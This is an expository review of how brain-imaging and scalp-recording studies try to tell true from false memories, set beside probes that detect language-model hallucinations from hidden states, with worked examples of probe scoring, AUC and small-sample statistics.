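# Telling true from false memories by brain activity, and detecting language model hallucinations from hidden states

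## False memories, hallucinations and how a detector is scored

A false memory is a memory of something that never happened, or that happened differently from how the person remembers it. In research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Much of the research on hallucinations concerns wrong answers to factual questions. In both cases, the way a claim is expressed is a poor guide to whether it is true. People can describe a false memory sincerely and in detail, and a model can give a wrong date in the same tone as a right one.

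Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, tested how well people can tell someone else's false memories from true ones. Each of 124 viewers watched videos of one person recalling a true emotional memory and a false one that researchers had implanted earlier. The viewers classified 61% of the false memories correctly, and 53% of the false memories of committing a crime. Shaw counts neither result as better than chance. In a second experiment, only 32% of the participants who heard the audio without the video classified the false memory correctly.

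Researchers in both fields have therefore looked for an internal signal that separates true from false when the report does not. Neuroscientists record brain activity while people remember, and computer scientists read the numbers inside a model while it answers.

### The word-list procedure

To look for such a signal in the brain, researchers need many false memories and must know for certain which memories are false. Word lists meet both needs. A participant hears *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream* and other words that people associate with sleep, but never the word "sleep". On a later memory test, many participants claim to have heard it.

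The psychologist James Deese published the first version in 1959. He was studying free recall, in which people write down whatever they can remember of a list. He wanted to predict intrusions, which are words people write down that were not on the list. Some of his 36 lists reliably led people to write down the missing theme word, and others did not. Lists whose words more readily bring the theme word to mind had higher rates of intrusion, with a correlation of 0.87.

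Psychologists mostly ignored the finding until Roediger and McDermott (1995) published *Creating False Memories*. They read six of Deese's best lists aloud to 36 students. After each list of 12 words, the students, who had been told not to guess, wrote down the words they remembered. They recalled 65% of the studied words and 40% of the missing theme words. They wrote down other unstudied words for only 14% of the lists, so they were not guessing wildly.

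A recognition test followed, in which the students rated each word from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old". Tests of this kind contain three kinds of item:

- Studied items were on the list. The students called 86% of them "old". An "old" answer to a studied item is true recognition.
- Related lures were not on the list but resemble what was. The theme word is the strongest kind, and the students called 84% of the theme words "old". An "old" answer to any unstudied item is false recognition. Weaker associates, such as "couch" for a list about chairs, drew 21%.
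- Unrelated new items have no connection with the lists. The students called 2% of them "old", which shows that they were not accepting every word put in front of them.

Marini, Agosta and colleagues (2012), in *True and False DRM Memories*, found almost the same pattern with Italian lists. Their participants answered "old" to 90% of studied words, 84% of theme words and about 1% of unrelated words. DRM stands for Deese, Roediger and McDermott, and is the usual name for the procedure. Participants in such experiments will even say which voice spoke the theme word, although nobody spoke it. But Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found large differences in how often they produced false memories.

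Remembering a word from a list is very different from remembering a crime. Researchers can also implant false memories of whole events, by enlisting a relative and repeatedly asking a participant about a childhood episode that never happened. *False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges, 2024) reports that about 15% of adults come to remember a plausible false event in detail. But Pérez-Mata and Diges found no study that had recorded brain activity for memories made this way. The brain evidence comes from simpler material, mostly words and pictures.

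### Which comparison isolates truth

Test items differ in whether the participant studied them and whether the participant calls them "old". The comparison relevant to truth is between true recognition, where the participant calls a studied item "old", and false recognition, where the participant calls an unstudied item "old". The participant believes the answer in both cases, so the remaining difference is whether they studied the item.

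Research on scalp recordings has long relied on comparing studied items that people correctly call "old" with new items that they correctly call "new". These items differ both in whether they were studied and in whether people believe they were, so a difference in the signal could reflect either. Other experiments compare lures that people accept with lures that they reject. None of these words were studied, so a difference in brain activity would reflect the decision rather than a trace of the original word.

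Even a comparison of true with false recognition has two confounds that a convincing experiment has to deal with. Roediger and McDermott's students were sure they had heard 75% of the studied words and 58% of the theme words, so a brain signal that simply rises with confidence would differ on average between true and false recognition, even if it carried no record of what the person heard. The words also differ, because a theme word is central to its list's meaning and most studied words are not.

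### Three ways of recording the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises around neurons when they become active. According to *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020), a review of the science for lawyers, current scanners can image the whole brain every one or two seconds, in cubes 2–3 mm wide called voxels. The images include deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is central to memory. But blood flow is an indirect measure of neural activity, and it changes over seconds, while recognising a word takes less than a second.

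An event-related potential (ERP) is the change in voltage that follows a particular event, such as a word appearing on a screen. ERPs are measured with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG timing is precise to milliseconds, but location is much less precise because the signal spreads on its way through the tissue. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* (2024) puts the spatial resolution of scalp EEG in centimetres. EEG also picks up mainly the outer layer of the brain and misses the hippocampus.

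Implanted electrodes give good information about both when and where brain activity occurs. Surgeons place them on or in the brains of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and some patients take memory tests while the electrodes are in place. Each contact records the activity of large populations of neurons within several cubic millimetres, according to the review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. The electrodes cover only part of the brain. *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* (2020) explains that safety limits their number and clinical needs determine where they go. Memory researchers therefore cannot choose the recording sites, and the brains they record from have epilepsy.

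One candidate signal for any of these methods is sensory reactivation, in which the brain areas that processed the original sight or sound become active again during remembering.

### Hidden states and probes

Recording is much easier in a language model, because researchers can inspect every number it computes. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, and in a large model it holds thousands of numbers. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

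Someone without access to a model's hidden states has to rely on output confidence, which is certainty measured from the model's output. This could be the probability of the tokens in the answer, the share of answers that agree when someone asks the same question ten times, or a confidence rating in the model's output when a user requests one. These measures are roughly equivalent to asking a witness how sure they are.

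A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states. The most common kind is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector h is the hidden state, and w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number times its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a value p between 0 and 1. For a hidden state of only two numbers, h = (2, 1), with w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0.2, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3 and p is 0.79, which we read as a 79% chance that the answer is correct.

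To train the probe, a researcher asks the model many questions with known answers, labels each of its answers right or wrong, and saves a hidden state for each, for instance the one at the last token of the answer. A program then adjusts w and b until p is high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. The language model does not change. Some brain research uses the same equation. For example, Murphy and Rissman describe a logistic regression that classifies faces as recognised or unfamiliar, with voxel activity in place of h.

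The choice of comparison matters here too. If a model's wrong answers usually have low confidence, a probe trained on all its right and wrong answers may only measure uncertainty, which output confidence already measures. Separating right from wrong answers that have equal confidence is a harder and more informative test.

### Average differences and single items

Most of the brain studies show that some measure is higher, on average, for true recognition than for false. Judging whether a single memory is true or false, called single-item classification, requires much more than a difference in averages.

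Marini and colleagues provide an example without any brain recording. After the word-list test, their participants sorted statements with two keys as fast as they could. Some statements were plainly true or false ("I am in front of a computer"), and others were about words from the lists ("I heard the word *butter*"). People respond faster when a statement they associate with truth shares a key with the true statements. Studied words had a stronger association with truth than theme words did, although each participant had called all of these words "old". The test therefore found a difference that the participants' answers did not show. But it relies on average reaction times over blocks of 60 trials, so it can't be used to judge whether the memory of any one word is true.

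A brain response can differ reliably on average between true and false recognition and still be a poor way to tell single trials apart. As a hypothetical example, suppose the response is higher for true recognition by 0.3 standard deviations, or about a third of the typical distance between a single response and the average for its kind. With 1,000 trials of each kind, the difference would be nearly seven times its standard error. Yet if the responses follow two bell curves of equal width, the best possible cut-off would sort only 56% of single trials correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Another 10,000 trials would make the estimate of the average difference more precise but would not raise the 56%.

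Scalp recordings depend heavily on averaging. Murphy and Rissman note that researchers typically need several hundred presentations to record one well-known component reliably. Repeating the same item is a poor solution in memory research, because a lure is no longer new to the participant after the first showing. Pérez-Mata and Diges add that people may change their answer when asked repeatedly about the same item.

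In *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False* (2009), Bernstein and Loftus wrote that they knew of no neurophysiological procedure that could predict whether a single memory was true. Researchers have since built classifiers that work on single trials, but a classifier can label every trial and still be wrong about the memories that matter. In 2024, Pérez-Mata and Diges still described reliably telling true from false memories as impossible in forensic work.

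### Scoring a detector with the AUC

A detector gives each item a score. If we grade it by choosing a cut-off and counting the correct decisions, the result depends on the cut-off and on the mix of items. In Roediger and McDermott's recognition test, true recognition accounted for about 57% of all "old" answers, so a detector that labelled all of them true would be right about 57% of the time without distinguishing true memories from false ones.

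Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

It is easy to compute by hand for a small set. Let three true memories score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pair each true memory with each false one and write 1 wherever the true one scores higher:

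| | False: 0.7 | False: 0.3 | False: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True: 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **True: 0.6** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **True: 0.4** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tied pair would count as half. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it unchanged. Adding a hundred more false memories with the same distribution of scores would also leave it unchanged. The AUC therefore does not determine a cut-off, and what it means for a particular memory depends on how common false memories are.

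The students' own confidence is a useful baseline for judging a brain signal. Among the words they called "old", they were sure of 87% of the studied ones (0.75 out of 0.86) and 69% of the theme words (0.58 out of 0.84). With only two levels of confidence, "sure" and "probably", the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap between those shares, or about 0.59. This figure is rough because it pools all the students. A brain signal with an AUC of 0.59 on the same words might provide no more information than the students' own reports. Similarly, a probe that only matches the AUC of a model's output confidence might provide no more information than that confidence.

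### Why the test items must be new

These scores mean little if researchers compute them on the same items they used to train the detector. A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers. With only 500 labelled answers, some set of weights will almost always sort all 500 perfectly, even if the labels are random. The problem is worse for brain scans, which have tens of thousands of voxels and perhaps a few hundred trials. Researchers therefore hold some items back during training and score the detector only on those.

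Testing on new items from the same source may still be too easy. A classifier trained on one person's scans can rely on peculiarities of that person's brain, so using it on strangers requires testing it on people who contributed no training data. If every lure in an experiment is a theme word, a detector can also score well by picking up the brain's response to theme words in general, whether or not the person heard them. One way to check for this is to include lists on which the participants did hear the theme word, and see whether the detector still labels it false.

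Probes carry the same risk when the type of question changes. A probe trained on questions about capital cities might learn that the model's answers about small countries are usually wrong. It would then do well on capitals missing from its training data, but could fail completely on questions about chemistry.

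## Visual cortex during true and false recognition of shapes

According to the sensory reactivation hypothesis, the brain retains a difference between studied words or pictures and falsely recognised lures (items that were not studied), because the person saw or heard only the studied items. A false memory should therefore produce less renewed activity in sensory areas than a true one, even when the person is just as convinced. In their review of the field, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Memory Distortion*, Schacter and Slotnick (2004) link this idea to earlier behavioural experiments in which people reported more sensory detail for true memories than for false ones.

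The hypothesis predicts that sensory cortex will be more active during true recognition than during false recognition. The difference should appear in auditory areas for words that people heard and in visual areas for shapes that they saw.

### Brain scans with spoken words

Daniel Schacter and colleagues published the first brain-imaging comparison of true and false recognition in 1996. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure where blood flow increases. Participants heard lists of 20 words related to a missing theme word and then took a recognition test in the scanner. PET cannot separate the responses to individual words, so the researchers tested studied words, theme words and unrelated words in separate blocks.

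True and false recognition both raised blood flow in frontal, parietal and medial temporal regions, compared with looking at a fixation mark. But one region, where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, was more active in true recognition than in false recognition. Other research had linked this region to processing and retaining sounds. The participants had heard the studied words but not the theme words, so the location fitted the hypothesis.

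In 1997 Schacter and colleagues ran a similar experiment with fMRI, which let them mix the three kinds of word in one test. They found no region that was more active for true recognition than for false. The 1996 experiment had tested each kind of word in its own block, which may have contributed to the difference it found.

Alternatively, the participants may have stored too little sensory detail for a scanner to detect. They had heard every word in the same voice and had no reason to remember how it sounded. Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, therefore made the sensory details more memorable. Twelve students watched a videotape of a man and a woman taking turns reading lists of 14 words, and had to remember each word and who read it.

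Cabeza and colleagues also roughly matched the studied words and lures for average strength of association with the theme, so that the lures would stand out less than theme words usually do.

The students answered "old" to 88% of studied words, 80% of lures and 12% of unrelated words. The hippocampus responded about equally to studied words and lures, and more to both than to unrelated words. In the left parahippocampal gyrus, a strip of cortex next to the hippocampus, studied words produced more activity than lures, while the responses to lures and unrelated words did not differ reliably. Cabeza and colleagues thought the hippocampal activity reflected meaning, which lures share with studied words, and the parahippocampal activity reflected sensory detail, which lures lack. This could explain how people can be confident in a false memory and still rate it lower for sensory detail than a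 true one.

This result has three limitations. The parahippocampal gyrus is neither auditory nor visual cortex, and Schacter and Slotnick describe the information behind its response as "sensory or contextual", which is broader than the hypothesis requires. The students also answered faster for studied words (1.42 seconds on average) than for lures (1.58 seconds), so some of the difference in brain activity could reflect how long they deliberated. Finally, Cabeza and colleagues selected voxels where the conditions differed, then tested the average response of those voxels for differences between the same conditions in the same scans. Voxels selected this way will tend to differ again, so the second test adds little evidence.

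Okado and Stark, in *Neural processing associated with true and false memory retrieval* (2003), used pictures instead. Participants read the names of common objects and, after each one, either saw a picture of the object or imagined one. To produce more errors on the later memory test, the experimenters then gave them a "lie test", urging them to claim that they had seen pictures they had only imagined. Finally, participants reported from inside the scanner which pictures they had seen. Visual areas at the back of the brain and the right parahippocampal gyrus were more active when participants correctly remembered seeing a picture than when they mistook an imagined picture for a seen one. This result was closer to what the hypothesis predicts, because both the material and the cortex were visual.

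### The shape experiment

Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter designed their 2004 experiment around the order in which the visual cortex processes an image. Neuroscientists divide the cortex into numbered Brodmann areas (BA). BA17, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and BA18 comes next. These early visual areas respond mostly to simple features such as edges. BA19 and BA37 are late visual areas, further along the pathway that processes whole objects.

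Participants studied lists of 144 abstract shapes. Each list contained 16 sets of nine shapes, and the shapes within a set resembled one another. A shape appeared for 2.5 seconds to the left or right of a central cross, and the participants had to remember both the shape and its side. The test that followed had 96 shapes in equal numbers of three kinds:

- studied shapes
- related shapes, which were unstudied but resembled a studied set
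- new shapes, which resembled none of the sets

Each test shape appeared in the centre of the screen. The participants answered "old and on the left", "old and on the right" or "new", and then "sure" or "unsure". They completed three rounds of study and test in the scanner. Slotnick and Schacter analysed data from 12 of the 14 Harvard students who took part, excluding two who had performed at chance and given too few responses.

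These 12 participants answered "old" to 63.7% of studied shapes, 55.6% of related shapes and 26.2% of new shapes. They were "sure" for 48.3% of studied shapes and 46.2% of related ones. Their memory for position was no better at distinguishing studied from related shapes. They gave the correct side for 73.9% of studied shapes, and for 73.3% of related shapes they gave the side where the similar shapes had appeared.

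An "old" answer in this experiment therefore says very little about whether the person had seen the shape. With equal numbers of studied and related shapes, the share of "old" answers that are right is

63.7 / (63.7 + 55.6) = 0.53

or 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Confidence would hardly help. If the "sure" rates were the same among the "old" answers as among all answers, ranking the answers by confidence would give an AUC of about 0.51.

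The experiment is a good test of the hypothesis because confidence, which was almost equal for studied and related shapes, can hardly explain a difference in the scans. Response times were also almost equal, at 2.22 seconds for true recognition and 2.23 seconds for false, so time spent deliberating can't explain a difference either.

The early visual areas BA17 and BA18 were more active during true recognition than during false recognition. No late visual area showed this difference. The late areas BA19 and BA37 were more active during both kinds of recognition than when participants correctly called new shapes "new". Parts of the early areas were also active during both, so early visual cortex responded during false recognition, but more weakly than during true recognition.

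Some frontal, parietal and motor regions were also more active in true recognition. Parts of the left temporal cortex that process language were more active in false recognition, and Slotnick and Schacter suggested that participants may have relied more on verbal strategies when they falsely recognised a shape. However, the hypothesis directly predicted only the difference in early visual regions.

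### Whether people can use the early signal

The participants accepted more than half of the related shapes, even though their early visual cortex responded differently to these than to studied shapes. Slotnick and Schacter argued that the participants had little or no conscious access to this difference. If they could have used it, they would have rejected most of the related shapes.

To test this, they looked at misses, which are studied shapes that a participant wrongly called "new". Hits and misses both involve shapes the participant had seen, so they differ only in what the participant believes. An area that contributes to conscious recognition should respond more to hits than to misses, while an area that registers earlier exposure without awareness should respond to both.

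Late visual areas responded more to hits than to misses. Early visual areas responded to both, compared with new shapes that participants had correctly rejected. Together with the comparison of true and false recognition, this gives the following pattern:

| Shape and answer | Early areas (BA17, BA18) | Late areas (BA19, BA37) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, called "old" | Higher | Higher |
| Studied, called "new" | Higher | Lower |
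| Related, called "old" | Lower | Higher |

Activity in early visual areas depended on what the participants had seen, while activity in late areas depended on what they answered. Slotnick and Schacter concluded that the early response was a form of implicit memory, an effect of past experience that does not require consciously remembering it. They proposed that it was repetition priming, in which processing something once changes how a person processes it the next time. People with amnesia can show priming for things they do not remember encountering.

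A follow-up experiment with 12 new participants found the same pattern of activity for hits and misses, using a stricter statistical threshold for the difference between them. This replicated the evidence that the early response is implicit. The follow-up included no related shapes, so it did not retest the difference between true and false recognition.

Participants who half-recognised a shape but hesitantly answered "new" might have had a weak conscious memory of it, and those trials could account for the response to misses in early visual areas. To address this objection, Slotnick and Schacter compared "sure" and "unsure" misses in two of these areas. The responses were similar, and studied shapes that participants were sure they had never seen still produced a higher response than new shapes.

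The evidence for that last step is weak. Only eight participants in the first experiment and seven in the follow-up had enough trials of each kind. The difference between sure misses and new shapes was not significant in either experiment (t = 1.42 and t = 1.67), and only the combined results reached p < 0.05. These t values imply a combined p of about 0.04 with one-tailed tests, which assume the direction of the difference in advance, and about 0.13 with two-tailed tests.

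A second objection is that priming usually reduces brain activity, because a familiar word or picture takes less processing the second time it is presented, whereas the early visual areas became more active. In their review, Schacter and Slotnick answer that the reductions come mainly from studies of familiar items. Experiments with unfamiliar faces and with line drawings of novel objects, both possible and impossible, found increases, and abstract shapes are more like these unfamiliar items. They consider the priming explanation viable but say it needs more evidence.

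People may be able to use the early signal to some extent. Participants answered "old" to studied shapes about eight percentage points more often than to related ones, and Slotnick and Schacter allowed that limited conscious access to the signal might explain part of this gap. They also suggested that a task requiring closer attention to visual detail might increase access.

If the early signal is priming, it depends heavily on seeing the same shape at study and at test, as participants did in Slotnick and Schacter's experiment. Earlier experiments in which people remembered pictures used words as cues, so participants did not see the pictures again, and these experiments found renewed activity mainly in late visual areas. "Reactivation" would then be a slightly misleading name for Slotnick and Schacter's result, because the early visual cortex was responding to a shape on the screen and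 not recreating one from memory. Such a signal would be of little use for judging a witness's account of an event, since nobody can show the witness the event again. It could also indicate only that the person had seen something before, not where or when.

### Twelve participants and a lenient threshold

An fMRI analysis tests thousands of voxels at once, so some will differ between conditions by chance. Slotnick and Schacter counted a voxel as active if it passed a one-tailed test at p < 0.05. About 500 of every 10,000 voxels would pass even if the brain responded identically in both conditions.

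They therefore accepted only clusters of at least 31 adjoining voxels. They set this minimum by simulating scans of pure noise and counting how often clusters of each size occurred. In the simulation they describe, each voxel received its own random number. In real scans, neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so chance clusters tend to be larger than in such a simulation, and a minimum of 31 may be too low. The standard software they used for most of the analysis would have required 57 voxels, even with a more permissive error rate for the whole brain (0.05 instead of 0.01). Slotnick and Schacter regarded the software's method as relatively strict.

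The sample size creates a different problem. With 12 participants, a difference passes a one-tailed test at p < 0.05 only if its average is at least 0.52 times its standard deviation across participants. If the true ratio were 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in four, and every time it did, it would overestimate the difference by at least 70%. Published effects from small samples therefore tend to be too large.

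Small samples make null results hard to interpret too. The argument for implicit memory depends partly on finding no difference between hits and misses in early visual areas, and a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Schacter and Slotnick acknowledge that null results need careful interpretation, and they cite the follow-up as support. The same caution applies to the 1997 experiment that found no difference between true and false recognition of words.

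The early visual difference may still be real. The hypothesis predicted its location, which makes it more credible than an unexpected cluster elsewhere would be. But the original p values are weak evidence by themselves, and it matters more whether other laboratories find the same difference with other materials.

### Experiments that found the difference again

Stark, Okado and Loftus (2010), in *Imaging the reconstruction of true and false memories*, used the misinformation procedure, in which participants witness an event, later receive an account of it that contains false details, and then take a memory test on the original event. Many participants report the false details as part of what they witnessed. Stark and colleagues presented the event visually and the misleading account as speech, so true memories should have involved visual cortex and false memories auditory cortex.

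True and false memories had similar brain activity overall, but differed in how they reactivated the early regions of visual and auditory cortex. The shape experiment also found the difference in early sensory cortex, although its procedure and the kind of false memory were quite different. A false memory that comes from misinformation does have a sensory origin, but not the one the person believes it has. To identify such a memory, a brain scan would need to show which source the activity matches, not just how much sensory activity there is.

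In a later misinformation experiment, researchers warned some participants about the misleading account. Compared with participants who received no warning, the warned participants had more activity in visual regions linked to the original event and less in auditory regions linked to the misleading account. Stronger visual reactivation was associated with fewer errors. These results suggest that people may be able to make some use of sensory reactivation, even if the early response to shapes is implicit.

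Dennis, Bowman and Vandekar (2012), in *True and phantom recollection*, studied recollection, which means remembering an item along with specific details of the experience, rather than just finding it familiar. In phantom recollection, people report such details for an item they never studied. Early visual cortex was more active in true recollection than in phantom recollection. Participants claimed a detailed memory in both cases, so the difference is unlikely to come only from how strong the memory felt.

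Dennis and colleagues also found more activity in the right hippocampus for true recollection than for false. Cabeza and colleagues had found no such difference when people recognized words, and there was none in the shape experiment either. The visual result has been more consistent across experiments than the hippocampal one.

In *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, Stephan-Otto and colleagues (2017) had 24 participants read the names of common objects, some with a picture and some without. The participants later saw the names again and reported whether each one had come with a picture. A region that includes part of early visual cortex was more active when participants remembered a picture they had seen than when they forgot one.

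This result fits the idea that visual cortex takes part in true memories of pictures, but it conflicts with the view that the early signal is implicit. In this experiment, an early visual area responded more to hits than to misses, so its activity varied with what participants reported. This happened even when the cue was a word, which cannot cause priming by a repeated image. The two experiments used different materials and tasks, so one does not refute the other, but the claim that early visual activity is inaccessible to consciousness does not seem to hold for all memories.

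### Visual activity in false memories

Jessica Karanian and Scott Slotnick have reported evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that false memories leave early visual cortex inactive. In a 2017 experiment, participants saw intact and scrambled images and later, when cued with a coloured disk, had to say whether an item had been intact or scrambled. The lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to shape, was more active when they wrongly remembered a scrambled item as intact than when they correctly remembered it as scrambled. In 2018 they reported that confident false memories of where something had appeared involved V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex.

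Fandakova and Dennis (2024), in *Introduction to the special issue*, cite these experiments as a reason to regard the role of visual areas in false memory as an open question. The 2017 result, however, comes from comparing false memories with correct answers about the same kind of item. It shows that a visual region can be active when people falsely remember a shape, but not that the activity is as strong as in a true memory. The sensory reactivation hypothesis is about this second comparison, between true and false memories. Slotnick and Schacter's participants also had some early visual activity during false recognition, and more during true recognition.

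This still makes it hard to judge single memories. Activity in early visual cortex could prove a memory true only if false memories never activated it. If false memories activate it less strongly than true ones, the judgement depends on where the cut-off is set, and the strength of the response also varies with the person, the material and the trial.

Emotion is one source of such variation. In *Emotional modulation of visual cortical reactivation during true and false memories*, participants saw scenes that served as cues for faces, and sometimes retrieved the wrong face. When the scene was negative, the fusiform cortex, a late visual region, was as active during these errors as during correct memories. When the scene was neutral, its activity during errors was as low as for faces that participants had failed to recognise. A detector using fusiform activity would therefore probably mistake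 false memories for true ones more often after a negative scene.

The results also depend on who takes part. Fandakova and Dennis describe an experiment by Spets, Karanian and Slotnick (2024) on memory for location, in which brain activity during true and false memories overlapped more in men than in women, including in V1. They also describe a study by Leger and colleagues in which more activity in the left fusiform gyrus was associated with better memory performance in American participants and worse performance in Taiwanese participants. Data from twelve Harvard students are therefore limited evidence that a signature holds for people in general.

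Brain activity also differs between kinds of false recognition. *Not All False Memories Are Created Equal* describes another scanning experiment with abstract shapes, which separated false recognition of related shapes from false recognition of unrelated ones. True recognition and related false recognition had similar activity in prefrontal, parietal and medial temporal areas, while unrelated false recognition involved regions that process language. A difference in brain activity that distinguishes true memories from one kind of false memory may therefore not distinguish them from another.

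### Pooling the experiments

Experiments with a dozen or two dozen participants are easier to interpret together than singly. *Event-related fMRI studies of false memory* (Kurkela and Dennis, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 28 studies, according to *Disentangling False Memories* (Pavela, Haldeman and Legault-Wittmeyer, 2025). Kurkela and Dennis used activation likelihood estimation, a method for finding places where the brain coordinates reported by different studies coincide more often than chance would predict.

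The regions that recurred most consistently in false retrieval were the medial superior frontal gyrus, the left precentral gyrus and the left inferior parietal cortex, none of which is a visual area. Frontal and parietal activity of this kind is common when people search their memory and evaluate what they find, and other work suggests that some of it depends on whether they believe they are remembering. In *The parietal memory network activates similarly for true and associative false recognition* (2017), an experiment with word lists, a set of parietal regions responded similarly to studied words and lures when participants called them "old", and less to lures that participants correctly rejected. Activity in these regions therefore gives little help in deciding whether a memory is true.

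In Kurkela and Dennis's meta-analysis, visual areas (the inferior and middle occipital gyri) appeared only in comparisons with true memories and in experiments with perceptually similar items. No analysis found a common cluster in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the parahippocampal gyrus. The parahippocampal difference that Cabeza and colleagues found is therefore not part of a consistent pattern across studies.

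The meta-analysis does not settle whether the sensory reactivation hypothesis is correct, however. Kurkela and Dennis looked for regions that studies consistently associate with false memories, whereas the hypothesis predicts where activity should be higher for true memories. Pooling also cannot remove problems in the original analyses. If several studies use lenient thresholds, the pooled data include their chance results along with the real ones. Differences that small studies failed to detect are also missing from the pooled data.

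Murphy and Rissman call the support for the hypothesis mixed, which seems right. The most consistent finding is that true and false memories share most of their brain activity. Several experiments have also found more activity in early sensory cortex for true memories, using materials as different as abstract shapes and misleading stories. But the evidence that this activity is implicit comes mainly from experiments with shapes, and later experiments have found early visual activity in false memories as well. Schacter and Loftus (2013), in *Memory and law*, describe conditions in which brain imaging can distinguish true from false memories in the laboratory, but give reasons to be sceptical about using it in court.

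## Scalp potentials for studied words and related lures

fMRI is too slow to show whether true and false recognition diverge before or after a person decides, but event-related potentials (ERPs) are fast enough. In 2000 Monica Fabiani, Michael Stadler and Peter Wessels published an ERP experiment with word lists, *True but not false memories produce a sensory signature in human lateralized brain potentials*. They looked for a trace of where on the screen each word had appeared. A lure should have no such trace, because it never appeared during study.

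### A trace of the study side

Participants studied lists of associated words that appeared to the left or right of the centre of a screen. A word shown on one side reaches the opposite hemisphere of the brain first. In the recognition test, every word appeared in the centre, which gives both hemispheres the same input. If the sensory reactivation hypothesis is right, the response to a studied word should still be slightly larger over the hemisphere that received it first during study.

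Each electrode also picks up much larger activity that has nothing to do with the study side. Rieck and Verhaeghen, in *False memory and aging*, a small attempt to repeat the experiment, describe how to remove it in two steps:

1. Take a matching pair of electrodes, one over each hemisphere. Subtract the voltage on the same side as the word's study position from the voltage on the opposite side. Activity that is equal in both hemispheres cancels out.
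2. Average the results for words studied on the left and words studied on the right. Activity that always favours one hemisphere, such as extra language processing on the left, cancels out too.

Suppose every test word produces 5 microvolts (µV) at both electrodes, the left hemisphere always adds 1 µV, and remembering a studied word adds another 0.4 µV at the electrode opposite its study side. A lure's study side is that of the list it belongs to.

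| Test word | Left electrode | Right electrode | Opposite side minus same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied on the right | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Studied on the left | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Lure, list on the right | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Lure, list on the left | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

The two studied rows average 0.4 µV, which is exactly the trace of the study side. The two lure rows average zero.

This design controls well for the usual confounds, because neither confidence nor a theme word's central place in its list would alone make the response switch hemispheres with the study side. A lure could still have produced a trace if participants thought of the theme word while reading its list and pictured it on the side where the list appeared. In the shape experiment, people usually assigned a related lure to the side where similar shapes had appeared.

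Fabiani and colleagues found the trace for studied words but not for lures, although participants claimed to remember many of the lures. In a University of Missouri press release about the experiment, *Telling the Truth About "False" Memory* (2000), Fabiani explains that false memories "have no sensory information to reactivate". According to Schacter and Slotnick, the difference appeared between 210 and 700 milliseconds after the test word. People usually take about a second to answer in such tasks, so the difference appeared before participants responded.

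Participants may not have been aware of the trace. Schacter and Slotnick cite a similar 1997 experiment in which people could not reliably say which side an item had appeared on. *Conscious and nonconscious memory effects are temporally dissociable* (Slotnick and Schacter, 2010) later used the same arrangement with abstract shapes, and classed sensory activity before 800 ms as nonconscious and later sensory activity as conscious. Fabiani's effect would fall in the nonconscious period.

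Rieck and Verhaeghen did not find the trace, but their experiment was too small and noisy to be evidence against it. After they excluded noisy recordings, seven younger and five older adults remained. Each person could contribute at most 36 studied words and 12 lures per side. They also analysed electrodes T7 and T8, whereas Fabiani and colleagues had found the effect at T5 and T6. The newer naming system, which includes T7 and T8, calls those earlier sites P7 and P8. They lie further back, closer to the visual cortex.

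Even if the trace is reliable, it has limited use as a test of truth. The subtraction requires knowing where each word would have appeared, and its second step combines words from both sides, so the result describes a set of words rather than a single word.

### Three old/new effects

Most ERP research on memory uses the simpler comparison of correctly recognised studied items with correctly rejected new ones. The voltage is usually more positive for the studied items, and researchers call this difference an old/new effect. Cadavid and Beato (2016), in *Memory Distortion and Its Avoidance*, describe three such effects:

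| Effect | Usual timing | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Early frontal (FN400) | 300–500 ms | Familiarity |
| Left parietal | 500–800 ms | Recollection |
| Late right frontal | About 800–1,900 ms | Monitoring |

Familiarity is a sense of having encountered something before, without the details that recollection brings back. In monitoring, a person evaluates what memory has produced, before or while deciding on an answer.

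Researchers infer these interpretations from the conditions that make the effects larger or smaller. For example, the left parietal effect is larger when people say they remember an item than when they say they just know it was there. The early effect is more controversial, because some researchers think it reflects how easily the brain processes a word's meaning. Researchers established the effects with true memories, so when a lure produces a left parietal effect, the person may be recollecting false details, or the effect may partly reflect the belief that the word is old.

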